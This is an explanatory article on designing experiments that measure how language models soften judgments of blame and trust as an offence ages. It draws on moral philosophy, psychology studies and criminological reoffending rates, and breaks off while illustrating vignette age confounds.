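# Measuring How Language Models Discount Misconduct as Time Passes

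## What it means to discount an old offence

To discount an old offence is to judge someone more mildly for it because it happened long ago. For example, an employee might invent taxi rides and hotel dinners on his expense claims and pocket about £600. Suppose two accounts of this are worded identically, except that he did it one year ago in the first and fifteen years ago in the second. A reader has discounted the offence if they think he deserves less blame in the fifteen-year version, or if they are more willing to let him handle money.

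Language models judge old offences whenever someone pastes in a job applicant's history or asks what to make of a relative's old betrayal. In *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026) worry that courts and employers can keep a record of wrongdoing forever, and that AI systems can turn it into a forecast of how trustworthy someone is today. It therefore matters how a model's judgments change with the age of an offence. They might soften steadily, soften for a while and then level off, or stay the same. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks a model for judgments of blame or trust and varies only the age of the offence, though researchers have used the same method to test many other details.

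### Changing one detail

In a vignette experiment, judges read short stories that differ only in the details the researcher changes. Here that detail is elapsed time, the time between the offence and the judgment. With human judges, researchers often give each version to a different group, because someone who sees more than one can guess what the study is about.

The researcher gives the language model a prompt containing the story and a question, such as "How much blame does he deserve, from 0 to 100?" The model generates its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in which piece comes next, so the same prompt can produce 70 on one run and 60 on another. The researcher therefore runs each version many times, each time in a fresh conversation so that the other version cannot influence the answer, and compares the averages. Plotting those averages against elapsed time gives the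 discount curve, which shows how the judgment of the same offence changes as more time passes.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the gender of the people in posts about personal conflicts and asked four models whether the poster was at fault. Making the other party female raised the odds of a verdict against the poster in all four, by a factor of 2.7 in Qwen-32B and 9.2 in GPT-5 mini. The larger factor would raise a 10 per cent chance of a guilty verdict to about 50 per cent.

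Researchers can ask models for ratings instead of verdicts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models rate blame and punishment in short stories about negligence and tested whether inducing anger beforehand changed the ratings. Under one of its methods, anger tended to raise both ratings, as it usually does in people, when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Without that reasoning, the effect shrank, vanished or reversed in some models. Researchers who report a discount curve should therefore state whether the models reasoned step by step.

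### Judging the act and judging the person

At least four questions about the employee are easy to confuse: whether the act was wrong, how much blame he deserves, how much anyone can rely on him now, and whether he did it. Time could affect each differently.

Malle's *Moral Judgments* (2021) gives the standard account of how wrongness and blame differ. It sorts the judgments psychologists measure into evaluations ("that's bad"), norm judgments ("that's forbidden"), wrongness judgments and blame judgments. People judge the wrongness of an intentional act that someone has already performed by considering the act and the reasons behind it. Blame is directed at the person, covers accidents as well, and comes in fine degrees. When people assign blame, they also consider the outcome, whether the person caused it and meant it, and whether he could have prevented it. It is therefore natural to ask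 how wrong someone's behaviour was and how much blame the person deserves.

An act's wrongness should stay the same as the years pass. Malle cites an experiment in which people judged a theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad the theft seemed to them, but not how morally wrong they judged it to be. If wrongness belongs to the type of act, inventing taxi rides was as wrong fifteen years ago as it was last year. Asking a model to rate wrongness is therefore a useful check. If its wrongness rating falls along with its blame rating, both may well reflect one general leniency.

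Blame is harder to predict. The main inputs on Malle's list are facts about the event, such as the employee's motives at the time and the sum he took, and these do not change as years pass. But Malle also holds that people blame in order to regulate one another's behaviour, and one could argue that blame has little left to regulate if the employee stopped fifteen years ago.

A trust rating expresses as a number how far others can rely on the person now. In Malle's scheme it is closest to the character judgment, which Malle separates from moral judgments proper because it is an inference *from* the event to the person. The two can differ, as in one study where people thought it more immoral to steal a dead chicken than to have sex with one, yet took the sex as the better sign of a bad or abnormal character. Because trust concerns the present, fifteen honest years bear on it directly, but they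 are little evidence of what the employee was thinking when he filled in the form.

How confident a judge should be that he did it depends on the evidence. If the story states as fact that he did it, the judge should stay nearly certain however much time has passed. If the story says only that an auditor suspected him, the case may weaken as receipts are lost and witnesses' memories fade, so a falling "blame" rating may reflect only doubt about whether he did it.

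Separate questions may still get similar answers. Malle reports studies in which people rated "wrong" and "blameworthy" almost alike, and suspects that the rating scales and the backward-looking wording hid a real difference. A model asked four 0-to-100 questions in a row could easily give similar ratings too.

Each of these judgments has its own discount curve, and the curve could take several shapes:

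- Flat: the rating is the same at one year and at fifteen.
- Steady decline: every further year takes off about as much as the last.
- Decline to a plateau: the rating falls for some years, then settles at a level above zero.
- Sudden drop: the rating holds until some threshold, perhaps seven or ten years, and then falls at once.
- Rise: the older offence draws the harsher rating.

### Whether time should count at all

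The philosophical literature does not support the simple view that a sensible judge becomes more lenient as an offence ages and that a flat curve is a defect.

Someone accused of wrongdoing has three familiar defences. The employee might offer a justification, that he had to get cash to a stranded colleague at once and had no honest way to do it, so the act was not wrong in the circumstances. He might have an excuse, such as that his manager threatened to sack him unless he signed. Or he might be exempt, because he was in the middle of a psychotic episode and could not grasp what he was doing. In *Time as a Moral Defense?*, Grandjean argues that the passage of twenty years is not a further defence. In Grandjean's view, time matters only because it makes room for other things that matter morally, such as reform, repentance and repair. According to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars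 recommend one another's work, the criminal-law theorist Dempsey gives time a more prominent place, allowing a person to admit he knew the act was wrong and still plead that too much time has passed for anyone to hold him to account.

Carlsson and Kitai-Sangero take a similar view to Grandjean's on the passage of time alone. Carlsson, in *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time*, says it would be "puzzling" if the mere passage of time made someone less blameworthy. Kitai-Sangero (2015), in *Between Due Process and Forgiveness*, studied the time limits that many legal systems place on prosecution and concluded that the passage of time by itself lacks the moral weight to override the competing considerations. This creates a difficulty for the expenses experiment. If a story changes only "one year ago" to "fifteen years ago" and a model's blame rating falls, either the model discounts for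 time as such, which these writers would call a mistake, or its rating reflects assumptions about what the employee did in the meantime.

The most obvious assumption behind discounting an old offence is that the offender has changed. Khoury (2022), in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, separates how blameworthy someone is at the time of the act from how blameworthy the same person is later. On this view, to resent someone is to see a flaw in him, so resentment fits only while the flaw remains. Khoury imagines a moral monster who, over a long enough life, becomes a moral saint with none of his old attitudes, and thinks it absurd to go on blaming the saint. More ordinary people change only partly, and their blameworthiness shrinks in proportion. If an employee's contempt for the rules has halved, so has his blameworthiness, and if some of that contempt never goes, his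 blameworthiness levels off above zero.

Carlsson objects that this lets people off in the wrong way. If a wrongdoer takes a pill that removes the flaw, purely to escape blame, Khoury's theory seems to imply that he succeeds. Khoury answers a related worry, about fickle people who wake up with new attitudes, by arguing that deep values connect to so much else in a person that losing them is normally slow and often painful. That explains why years usually have to pass, but it doesn't answer the pill objection, because Carlsson can stipulate that the pill works.

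In *Still Guilty*, Clarke holds that anyone who is once blameworthy for something is always blameworthy for it. A prisoner who completes his sentence may owe nothing more, but he has not become innocent, and Clarke thinks moral guilt works the same way. Clarke adds that if blame required a present flaw, even the worst villains in history would have stopped being blameworthy when they died. Clarke (2025) defends the permanent view again in *Is blameworthiness terminable?*, against the philosopher Benjamin Matheson.

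Clarke's position still allows that resentment can become unreasonable if it never eases, and that a day may come when, all things considered, nobody should go on blaming the offender. Fazeli (2026), who thinks blameworthiness can end, draws the same distinction in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* between being worthy of blame and being someone others ought to blame. This distinction affects how an experiment should word its questions. If Clarke is right, the correct answer to "How much blame does he deserve for what he did?" stays the same over time, but on either view the correct answer to "How much should his employer still hold it against him?" could fall.

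### Putting the wrong right

*Addressing the Past* (Phillips, 2022) offers an alternative to the idea that time matters because people change. It starts from the mixed feelings people have about very old wrongs. Phillips thinks people respond to a wrong through processes that deal with it, and these take time. He doesn't think the mixed feelings come from uncertainty about whether the wrongdoer still has a flaw, as they would if blame tracked one. On this view, what matters years later is whether anyone has dealt with the wrong, and how. An employee who confessed and paid back the £600 in the first month has done most of what the intervening years could be used for, while one who kept quiet has not, even if he has become a nicer person.

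Carlsson thinks that if two people did equally bad things in the same frame of mind, and only one has felt guilty about it, that person is now less blameworthy, because what a wrongdoer deserves is to feel guilt. Fazeli argues that blameworthiness shrinks as the wrongdoer receives the harm he deserves, so an employee who lost his job over the claims would be less blameworthy than one who went unpunished. Clarke would say that the dismissed employee deserves less further punishment but is just as guilty as before.

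If addressing the wrong is what counts, leaving it unaddressed can make matters worse, and it no longer looks perverse for blame to rise with time. Verdict's *Moral Statutes of Limitation and Restorative Justice for MeToo Claimants* (2018), a legal commentary, contrasts a minor offence, where a complaint after thirty years may be a complaint about nothing, with a violent crime that the offender never acknowledged. In those thirty years he may have lied about the victim in public or retaliated against her. Douglas's *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past* builds a theory of punishment on the idea that an old man may be culpable for repeatedly failing to make up for what he did at twenty, even if he is no longer fully culpable for the act itself. Strictly, the lies, the retaliation and the failure to make amends look like new wrongs. Fazeli raises that possibility without settling it, and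 it affects how to interpret a result. If a model blames the silent employee more at fifteen years than at one, it may be adding blame for the years of silence while its rating of the original claims stays the same.

Douglas also discusses the best-known example in favour of a discount, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl, and Parfit suggests he may no longer deserve punishment. Allen Buchanan pointed out that a life of peace work may count as partial amends, so the example cannot show that seventy years, or a changed personality, would be enough without the good works. Douglas then imagines an enthusiastic participant in Nazi mass killings who is now old, healthy and unrepentant, and finds it much less clear that he should get any discount.

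### What is left for trust

Faded evidence and changed standards are also reasons to go easier on an old case, though neither concerns the employee's later life. Faded evidence bears on whether he did it, and affects blame and trust only through that doubt. Changed standards bear on blame and perhaps on wrongness. When the University of Edinburgh took the philosopher David Hume's name off a building, it acknowledged that his racism was not uncommon in his day but still called it distressing now, according to a 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. In such cases the date of the act is what matters, and elapsed time is only a stand-in for it. Changed standards give little reason to excuse invented taxi rides from fifteen years ago, since hardly anyone thinks they were respectable then.

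When deciding whether to trust someone, the most important reason to discount an old offence is that the person has changed. The philosophers' dispute about permanent guilt doesn't matter here, since someone can agree with Clarke about blame and still trust the man with the company credit card. Douglas notes that a wrong from the distant past is, on its own, weak evidence that a person is dangerous today, and criminologists have measured how fast the risk of reoffending falls. Fenwick and colleagues want the law to limit the weight given to older records, because an entry can be accurate and still mislead people about who someone is now. Having served a penalty is little reason to trust the man unless it changed him.

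The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* explains why most philosophers would resist calling a falling curve forgiveness. Exonerating the employee means concluding that he did not do it, and excusing him means concluding that it was not his fault. Someone who forgives him still judges that he did wrong and had no good excuse, but stops holding it against him. Many philosophers also think that only the victim can forgive, which would rule out a language model reading about a stranger's expenses, whatever rating it gives. Forgiving does not oblige anyone to rely on the offender again. On the more common view, a victim can forgive a dangerous repeat offender and still keep away from him, so low ratings for both blame and trust are consistent.

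## How people judge old offences, and how fast reoffending risk falls

A model's discount curve is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. For blame, the best comparison is with psychologists' studies of how people judge recent and old offences. These show how people ordinarily discount an offence as time passes, whether or not the discount is justified. For trust, a firmer standard is the rate of reoffending, which criminologists have measured by following offenders for years.

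### Offences within one lifetime

*A Tale of Two Tweets* (Dawson, Williams and Wilson, 2025) reports the three human experiments closest to the expenses case. The 2,296 participants judged a public figure who had once tweeted racist statements. They judged the figure less harshly when more time had passed since the tweet, and also when the figure had been younger at the time of writing it.

Old tweets suit this kind of experiment because they can still be read, so a milder judgment is unlikely to come from doubt about whether the person wrote them. In mock-jury work such as that of Fraser and colleagues, such doubt is central because jurors decide whether an old allegation is true. Dawson and colleagues also examined age as well as time, which helps because a story that makes an offence older without changing the offender's present age also makes him younger when he committed it, and readers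 may be excusing his youth.

Judgments also depended heavily on politics. Liberals saw less possibility of redemption for anti-Black tweets, and conservatives were less forgiving of anti-White ones, regardless of the age of the tweet or the tweeter. *A Tale of Two Tweets* (Dawson, 2021), a master's thesis with an earlier version of the experiments and 2,018 participants, found the same split in how much punishment people wanted. Testing a model with a single politically loaded offence therefore risks measuring its reaction to the topic, which could be much larger than a real effect of time.

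Partisans also disagreed about how long ago the tweet felt, which complicates an older, simpler result. *The Perception of Time Heals All Wounds* (Wohl and McGrath, 2007) reports three experiments on people's willingness to forgive someone who had wronged them. In the first, people were more willing to forgive when more time had passed. In the second, which used a hypothetical wrong, and the third, which used a real one from the participant's own life, people who saw the wrong as further away were more willing to forgive it.

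Wohl and McGrath take this to mean that a sense of distance is central to forgiving. The partisan results suggest that willingness to forgive can also affect the sense of distance, since someone who wants to hold a tweet against a politician may come to feel that it is recent. Both could be true, and either way the number of years in a story is only part of what affects a person's judgment.

Willingness to forgive also isn't a measure of blame, because it could rise over fifteen years while blame stayed the same. The tweet experiments are the better comparison for a model that judges a stranger, and Wohl and McGrath's experiments are the better one for a model that advises a victim.

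Time can also change which facts people attend to. *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, a review article, describes an experiment about a killing that took place either two weeks or 75 years ago. For the older killing, participants cared more about whether the killer had the malevolent goal in mind when he struck, and less about whether he was aware and in control of the blow itself. Researchers found the same shift when they moved an event from Canada, where the participants lived, to Russia. This shift would not change the verdict in most stories. The employee who invented taxi rides, for example, both meant to deceive and knew what he was typing. It would matter in a story where someone has the intention but not the control, such as a man who intends to kill someone and then does so by accident.

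### Offences from other centuries

*The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* covers a far longer span, from the present back to medieval times. Its two experiments tested when people stop judging past actions by today's standards. The older the act, the less blameworthy people found the person who did it, and the less likely they were to say that their own moral standards applied. They discounted highly harmful acts, such as sexual assault, less than others.

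The second experiment looked for the reason and found that people are more lenient towards someone from the past if they think that person could not have known the act was wrong. In a later version of the abstract, the researchers describe this as only a partial explanation. Ignorance is an ordinary excuse, and the date of an act is a clue to what people around the offender thought of it. A medieval landlord who beats his servant, for example, gets some leniency because everyone around him thinks it normal.

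Fessler and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, used evolutionary theory to predict that people would condemn acts from long ago or far away less strongly than acts in the here and now. They reasoned that condemning a wrongdoer risks retaliation from him or his friends, while the benefits, mostly to one's reputation, come from one's own community. To test the prediction, they interviewed 30 to 49 people in each of seven places, five of them small-scale societies. Participants heard short stories about plainly unjust harm, such as a rape or a man beating his wife without provocation, and rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again as if it had happened long ago.

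Condemnation fell in all seven places, but researchers disagreed about how much. Their dispute is relevant to anyone measuring a discount curve because both sides used the same data. Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, counted responses instead of comparing averages. The table gives their figures for how responses changed when the act was set in the distant past.

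| Place | Still rated the act bad (%) | Did not soften at all (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane', Bolivia | 77 | 59 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 92 | 78 |
| Karo Batak, Indonesia | 91 | 67 |
| Storozhnitsa, Ukraine | 89 | 56 |
| Sursurunga, Melanesia | 97 | 81 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 86 | 75 |
| California | 90 | 81 |

In every place, most responses stayed the same or became harsher. Piazza and Sousa concluded that most people regard serious injustice as wrong at all times.

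Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that the relevant comparison is between the number of people who softened and the number who hardened. If the date made no difference, the two should be about equal. Averaged across the societies, the share who softened was more than nine times the share who hardened. The exact ratio may not be reliable, because Piazza and Sousa's own tally, which pools the time question with two others, shows a good deal more hardening. Fessler and colleagues also pointed out that the scale had only two grades of condemnation, so a participant who felt slightly less strongly about an old rape could only show it by moving from "extremely bad" to "bad".

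Fessler and colleagues have the better argument on the narrow question, because time does soften these judgments on average. But in Piazza and Sousa's counts, about 71 per cent of responses did not soften at all, while the rest dropped by a step or more. A gradual decline in the average can therefore hide a large group whose judgments do not change. The same could happen with a model that gives its usual rating on most runs and a much lower one on a few, so researchers should look at the individual answers as well as the mean.

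Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used a finer scale in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, from 1 (extremely bad) through 5 (neither good nor bad) to 9 (extremely good). Their final sample was 52 people recruited on the streets of Seoul and 69 on the streets of Los Angeles, who judged six stories, including theft from a stranger, cheating in a market and bribing a witness. When the acts were set in the distant past, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.31 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.64 in Seoul.

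The reported partial eta squared values for these shifts are 0.28 and 0.34, which psychologists would usually call large, even though the ratings changed only modestly. Moving the acts into the distant past took people in Los Angeles about a tenth of the way from their original rating to neutral, and people in Seoul about a fifth. Partial eta squared measures how much of the relevant variation in ratings is associated with the change of date. When the same people rate both versions, their lasting differences are excluded, so a small shift that most of them share can produce a high value. A language model's curve should be compared with the human shifts in scale points, because a model run hundreds of times can produce a large effect size from a change too small to notice.

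Another weakness of the design for this purpose is that each participant rated the story twice, first as told and then after the interviewer asked them to suppose it had happened long ago. Some people will take the second question as a hint that the date should matter. Others will stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which Fessler and colleagues expect to happen often. A model asked both questions in one conversation could show either pattern. Researchers would have to ask them that way for a close comparison with these studies, but would use a fresh conversation for each question to measure the effect of time without this interference.

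These studies also asked how good or bad the act was, which in Malle's scheme is an evaluation, not a judgment of wrongness or blame. The softening is still a problem for anyone who wants to use a wrongness rating as a check that should stay the same as time passes. If people soften their ratings even when asked about the act itself, a model trained on human writing may well do so too, and that would not necessarily mean the experiment had gone wrong.

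### Why fifteen years and five hundred years are different questions

Someone who falsified his expenses fifteen years ago is probably still alive. He may have changed, apologised, repaid the money or done it again, and somebody may have to decide whether to give him a company card. People also accepted the rule he broke as much then as they do now. The medieval landlord is dead and cannot reform. People judging him want to know whether he could have known better, which depends on the century he lived in, not on how many years have passed.

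Both cases can produce a falling line, for unrelated reasons. If an experimenter asked a model about offences that were one, fifteen, fifty and five hundred years old and joined up the points, the result would look like a single discount curve but would mix two phenomena. If the line levelled off between fifteen and fifty years and dropped further at five hundred, the later drop might only mean that at some date the model's answers began to reflect what people in the past believed, not that blame had started to fade again.

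Ideas about what counts as a racist joke have changed within the lifetimes of people who are still posting, so part of the leniency towards old tweets could reflect older standards rather than the passage of time. Expense fraud, theft and breaking a promise to a friend are safer choices for measuring the effect of time.

People continued to condemn medieval sexual assault more than lesser medieval wrongs, perhaps because they find it hard to believe that anyone could have thought it harmless. This is a reason to include offences of different seriousness when testing a model. It isn't evidence that people forgive a fraud faster than an assault within one lifetime, although that may also be true.

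Fessler and colleagues' explanation does not apply directly to language models, which have no neighbours to impress and no reason to fear a wrongdoer's relatives. If a model's ratings still soften with distance, the most likely reason is that people write less harshly about distant wrongs and the model learned from their writing.

### Experiments where distance made judgments harsher

Some psychologists have predicted the opposite, that a wrong act looks worse from a distance. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space or socially. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, reasoned that moral principles are abstract and extenuating details are concrete, so people judging a distant act should give the details less weight.

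Their stories suited this prediction well. In one, a brother and sister have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and agree to keep it secret. In another, a family eats the body of a dog that a car has killed. A reader who imagines the first story happening soon may notice that nobody got hurt, while a reader who imagines it further in the future sees only incest. Participants in Israel imagined the acts happening either the next day or the next year, and judged them more severely when they were a year away.

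Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to build on this result but repeatedly found the reverse. In their first study, 34 Northwestern University students began with a writing exercise about staying healthy. Half wrote *why* they would do it, then why they wanted that, and so on through four answers, which is supposed to put people in an abstract frame of mind. The others wrote *how* they would do it, in increasing detail, which is supposed to put people in a concrete one. Everyone then judged four acts, including the incest and the dog. The abstract group judged them less harshly, averaging 2.55 on a scale where 5 was the harshest rating, compared with 3.67 for the concrete group.

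Gong and Medin thought the exercise might have caused their result, so they also repeated the Israeli time experiment with 36 Northwestern students. Again the result was the opposite of the Israeli one, with students judging acts a year away more mildly than acts the next day.

In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014), Žeželj and Jokić repeated the time experiment with a larger sample of 116 Serbian students, enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. They found almost no difference between judgments of acts set the next day and acts set the next year. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), the average ratings were −2.44 and −2.32. When they combined the data from all three laboratories, covering 210 people, the averages were −2.89 and −2.76.

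The three laboratories therefore found harsher, milder and unchanged judgments using nearly the same materials. Gong and Medin, in their *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, suggest that culture may explain this, because people in different countries may think about the future differently. That is possible, but the Israeli and American time experiments had 58 and 36 participants, and chance could easily produce opposite effects in samples that small. The combined data are consistent with a small effect of time in either direction, but give little reason to believe in a large one.

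There is now also reason to doubt the theory's first step, that distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, they found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the experiment they were repeating. Defenders of the theory reply that too many participants were inattentive, but inattention would have to be extraordinarily common to explain a gap that size.

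Even if the original result had held up, it would not predict a rising curve for old offences. Eyal and colleagues' participants imagined *future* acts, and people judge future and past acts differently. Medical Xpress (2016) describes experiments in which the psychologist Eugene Caruso gave adults stories about identical events set equally far in the future or the past. People judged the future misdeed to be more deliberate, less moral and more deserving of punishment. A person who will do something next year has also had no time to reform or make amends for it.

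Eyal and colleagues also used unusual acts, chosen because the details made them harmless, whereas the studies of old tweets and distant crimes used acts that wronged someone. The two conditions in Eyal and colleagues' study were only one year apart.

In their follow-up, Eyal and colleagues asked some of 83 students to think about why the person in each story did it, asked others to think about how, and gave the rest no such instruction. Students who had thought about why reported thinking more about the circumstances and less about the moral principle, and they tended to judge the act less harshly. Asking a model to explain an offender's reasons before rating him may also make its ratings more lenient, so a researcher would need to request the explanation at every elapsed time or at none.

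### How to measure the risk of a new offence

None of these experiments can establish how much discounting is right. For judgments of trust, there is at least a relevant fact, which is how likely the person is to do something wrong now.

The obvious statistic is the share of offenders who have reoffended within, say, ten years. It is the wrong one for this purpose, because it describes the whole group from the day of the first offence. An employer looking at a man with nine clean years wants to know about people who have also had nine clean years. Criminologists therefore use the hazard rate:

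> hazard in a given year = people whose first new arrest comes in that year ÷ people with no new arrest when the year began

An invented example shows how different the two can be. In a group of 1,000 people who have just been arrested for the first time, half have a 30 per cent chance of a new arrest in any year and half have a 3 per cent chance. Each person's chance stays the same from year to year.

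In the first year police arrest 150 people from the risky half and 15 from the safe half, which is 165 out of 1,000, a hazard of 16.5 per cent. Those people leave the calculation, so the second year begins with 835. Police arrest about 120 of them, a hazard of 14.3 per cent. By the start of the tenth year police have arrested about 60 per cent of the original group, and about 400 people are left. They arrest about 17 of these during the year, so someone who got through the first nine years without arrest has a 4.4 per cent chance of being arrested in the tenth.

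The hazard fell by almost three quarters, although no one in the example reformed, because the risky people left the pool. They made up half of it at the beginning, but only about 20 of the remaining 400 people by the tenth year. In real life people do change, and they also grow older, which lowers almost everybody's risk of arrest. But a falling hazard doesn't by itself show that anyone has reformed, since some of those who look reformed were never very likely to reoffend.

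### When the risk approaches that of other people

Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway applied this method to police records from Philadelphia and Racine, Wisconsin. The Philadelphia data covered 13,160 males born in 1958. The researchers compared the risk of arrest, year by year, for people arrested when young and people of the same generation with no record.

A post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, sums up the result as roughly equal rates after about seven years. *Megan Kurlychek*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of the researcher, says that the gap shrinks dramatically and the risks become similar after six to seven years, but that a small difference remains. That difference may be negligible for a night watchman's job but may matter for a job with sole charge of a vault.

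In the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura asked when an employer could reasonably stop looking at an old record. More than 80 per cent of American employers ran background checks at the time. The two researchers used the records of some 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State came in 1980. Their main comparison was with the general population of the same age, which includes people who have been in trouble themselves. An ex-offender's risk can fall all the way to that population's level, which is easier to reach than the risk of someone with no record.

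For people first arrested at 18, the time it took depended on the offence:

| First arrest, at age 18 | Clean years until the risk matched the general population's |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 3.8 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.3 |
| Robbery | 7.7 |

In an interview for the National Institute of Justice (2009), Blumstein said that people whose first offence is robbery are clearly a higher risk than those whose first offence is burglary, so they have to wait longer for their risk to become low enough. When the interviewer mentioned having heard seven years, Blumstein did not commit to that figure and returned to the differences between offences. Nakamura added that the wait is longer for people first arrested at an early age.

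Blumstein and Nakamura believe an employer should no longer treat the record as relevant beyond that point, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment* (2011). This recommendation rests on a statistical finding, and one can accept the finding but draw the line elsewhere. An employer choosing between two otherwise identical applicants might still prefer the one with no record because of the small gap that Kurlychek and colleagues found.

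These figures are a poor guide to the exact risk for the man with the invented taxi rides, because they come from arrests in a few American places decades ago and mostly concern young people. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of offending, since police miss many offences and sometimes arrest innocent people, and expense fraud often ends in a quiet dismissal without any police involvement. The general pattern is more likely to apply to him. Risk is highest soon after the offence, falls fastest in the early years and then levels off near that of comparable people.

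This supports model trust ratings that recover quickly and then level off. If a model rated an employee with fifteen clean years no more trustworthy than one with a single clean year, its ratings would fail to reflect good evidence. A rating that stayed low for seven years and then jumped would look more like an imitation of a legal or company rule than a response to risk, because the risk of reoffending doesn't change abruptly on an anniversary.

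This holds only if the model knows that the person did not reoffend during those years. "He did it fifteen years ago" gives the elapsed time but leaves open whether he kept doing it undetected. Hazard rates describe people with no new arrest on record, so they can serve as a standard only for stories which state that the offender has none. Even then, good conduct in a job with no expense account would be weak evidence of what he would do with one.

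### Why the standard does not apply to blame

In the invented example, where nobody changes, an employer should trust someone far more after nine clean years than after none. Those years are evidence that he belongs to the safe half, but they give no reason to think that his attitude when he committed the offence was better than it seemed, or that it has improved since. On Khoury's view he is as blameworthy as before because he has the same flaws, and on Clarke's view he would be just as blameworthy even if he had changed. Trust can therefore reasonably recover while blame stays the same, and a model's ratings can show this pattern without being inconsistent.

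Being young at the time of an offence can reduce blame but raise the risk of reoffending. Dawson and colleagues found that people judged a public figure less harshly if the figure had been younger when posting the tweet. Most people would say that an 18-year-old deserves less blame than a 35-year-old for the same act, since he had less experience and self-control. Yet Nakamura's remark about early arrests means that, for a given first offence, someone who started young usually needs more clean time before his risk matches that of his peers. A model that treats youth as a reason for leniency on every question will get the trust rating wrong, at least in the early years.

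The seriousness of an offence can also affect blame and risk differently. A grave offence need not count for longer in both respects. People discount highly harmful acts less, and robbery predicts reoffending for longer than burglary does, but the robbery figure reflects how often robbers offend again, not how serious robbery is. Suppose that a man once killed his business partner in a quarrel over money, and that people who do this almost never harm anyone again. He could deserve severe blame for the rest of his life and still be a safe tenant after a few years. Conversely, a habit of small thefts may deserve little blame but be a very good reason not to leave someone alone with the till.

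People may not separate these questions well either. Participants who rate someone less harshly for an old tweet may think that he is less guilty, that he is unlikely to do it again, or that it is petty to bring it up now. If a model's blame ratings fall at the same rate as the reoffending hazard, the ratings may reflect how likely the person is to reoffend rather than how much blame he deserves.

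## Writing vignettes in which only the age of the offence changes

The closest template for a discounting experiment is the correspondence audit, used in research on hiring discrimination. A researcher submits job applications that are identical except for a detail that suggests the applicant's race or gender, usually the name, and compares the responses. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to language models. They took the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, covering four racial groups and two genders. Only the name, the pronouns and other signs of race or gender changed. Eight models rated the versions from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They generally scored women moderately above men, and minority applicants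 moderately above White ones. Every applicant appeared in all eight versions, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gaps.

To measure a discount curve, the researcher changes the age of an offence instead of a name. A gap between names is a sign of bias, because a name has no bearing on whether someone can teach, but a gap between old and recent offences isn't necessarily bias, since fifteen honest years may be a good reason to trust someone. Changing the date of an offence also tends to change what a reader assumes has happened since, and most of the work of writing the vignettes is dealing with those assumptions.

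### One story at several dates

Here is the expenses case as a vignette, with the offence one year in the past:

> Daniel is 42. One year ago, when he was 41, he claimed £600 in expenses from the firm that employed him, for taxi rides and hotel dinners he had invented. An accountant questioned the receipts that afternoon, and Daniel admitted forging them. The firm took back the money and gave him a written warning. The staff handbook, which he had signed, described false claims as fraud.

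To change how long ago the offence happened, the researcher rewrites the opening and leaves everything from "he claimed £600" onwards unchanged. The new opening has to change either Daniel's age at the time of the offence or his age now.

| Offence | Same age at offence | Same present age |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | Daniel is 22. Yesterday he … | Daniel is 42. Yesterday he … |
| 1 year ago | Daniel is 23. One year ago, when he was 22, he … | Daniel is 42. One year ago, when he was 41, he … |
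| 5 years ago | Daniel is 27. Five years ago, when he was 22, he … | Daniel is 42. Five years ago, when he was 37, he … |
| 20 years ago | Daniel is 42. Twenty years ago, when he was 22, he … | Daniel is 42. Twenty years ago, when he was 22, he … |

Everything else in the story happened on or before the day of the claim, so the story makes sense at every date. "He apologised a month later" would be impossible in the "yesterday" version, and "He has never apologised" would describe one year of silence in one version and twenty in another.

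If the experiment uses several offences, each of them has to appear at every date. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe the error that can otherwise result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which reports correspondence audits of five recent models. When they reworded their instructions for a subset of job applications, Black applicants seemed to do worse by 0.32, but the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications with each other, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01. A discounting experiment that put its mildest offences at the longest intervals would produce a falling curve for the same reason.

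### Two ages and an interval

The two columns of the table exist because of a piece of arithmetic:

> present age = age at offence + elapsed time

Changing how long ago an offence happened also changes the offender's age at the time or his current age. If Daniel forged the receipts at 22, he is 23 in the one-year story and 42 in the twenty-year story. If he is 42 in both, he was 41 when he forged them in the first and 22 in the second. Leaving his age out doesn't solve the problem, since the model may guess it.

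Running both series shows how much the ages matter. Suppose a model gives these (invented) blame ratings:

| Story | Blame rating |
|---|---|
| 22 then, 23 now | 70 |
| 41 then, 42 now | 80 |
| 22 then, 42 now | 50 |

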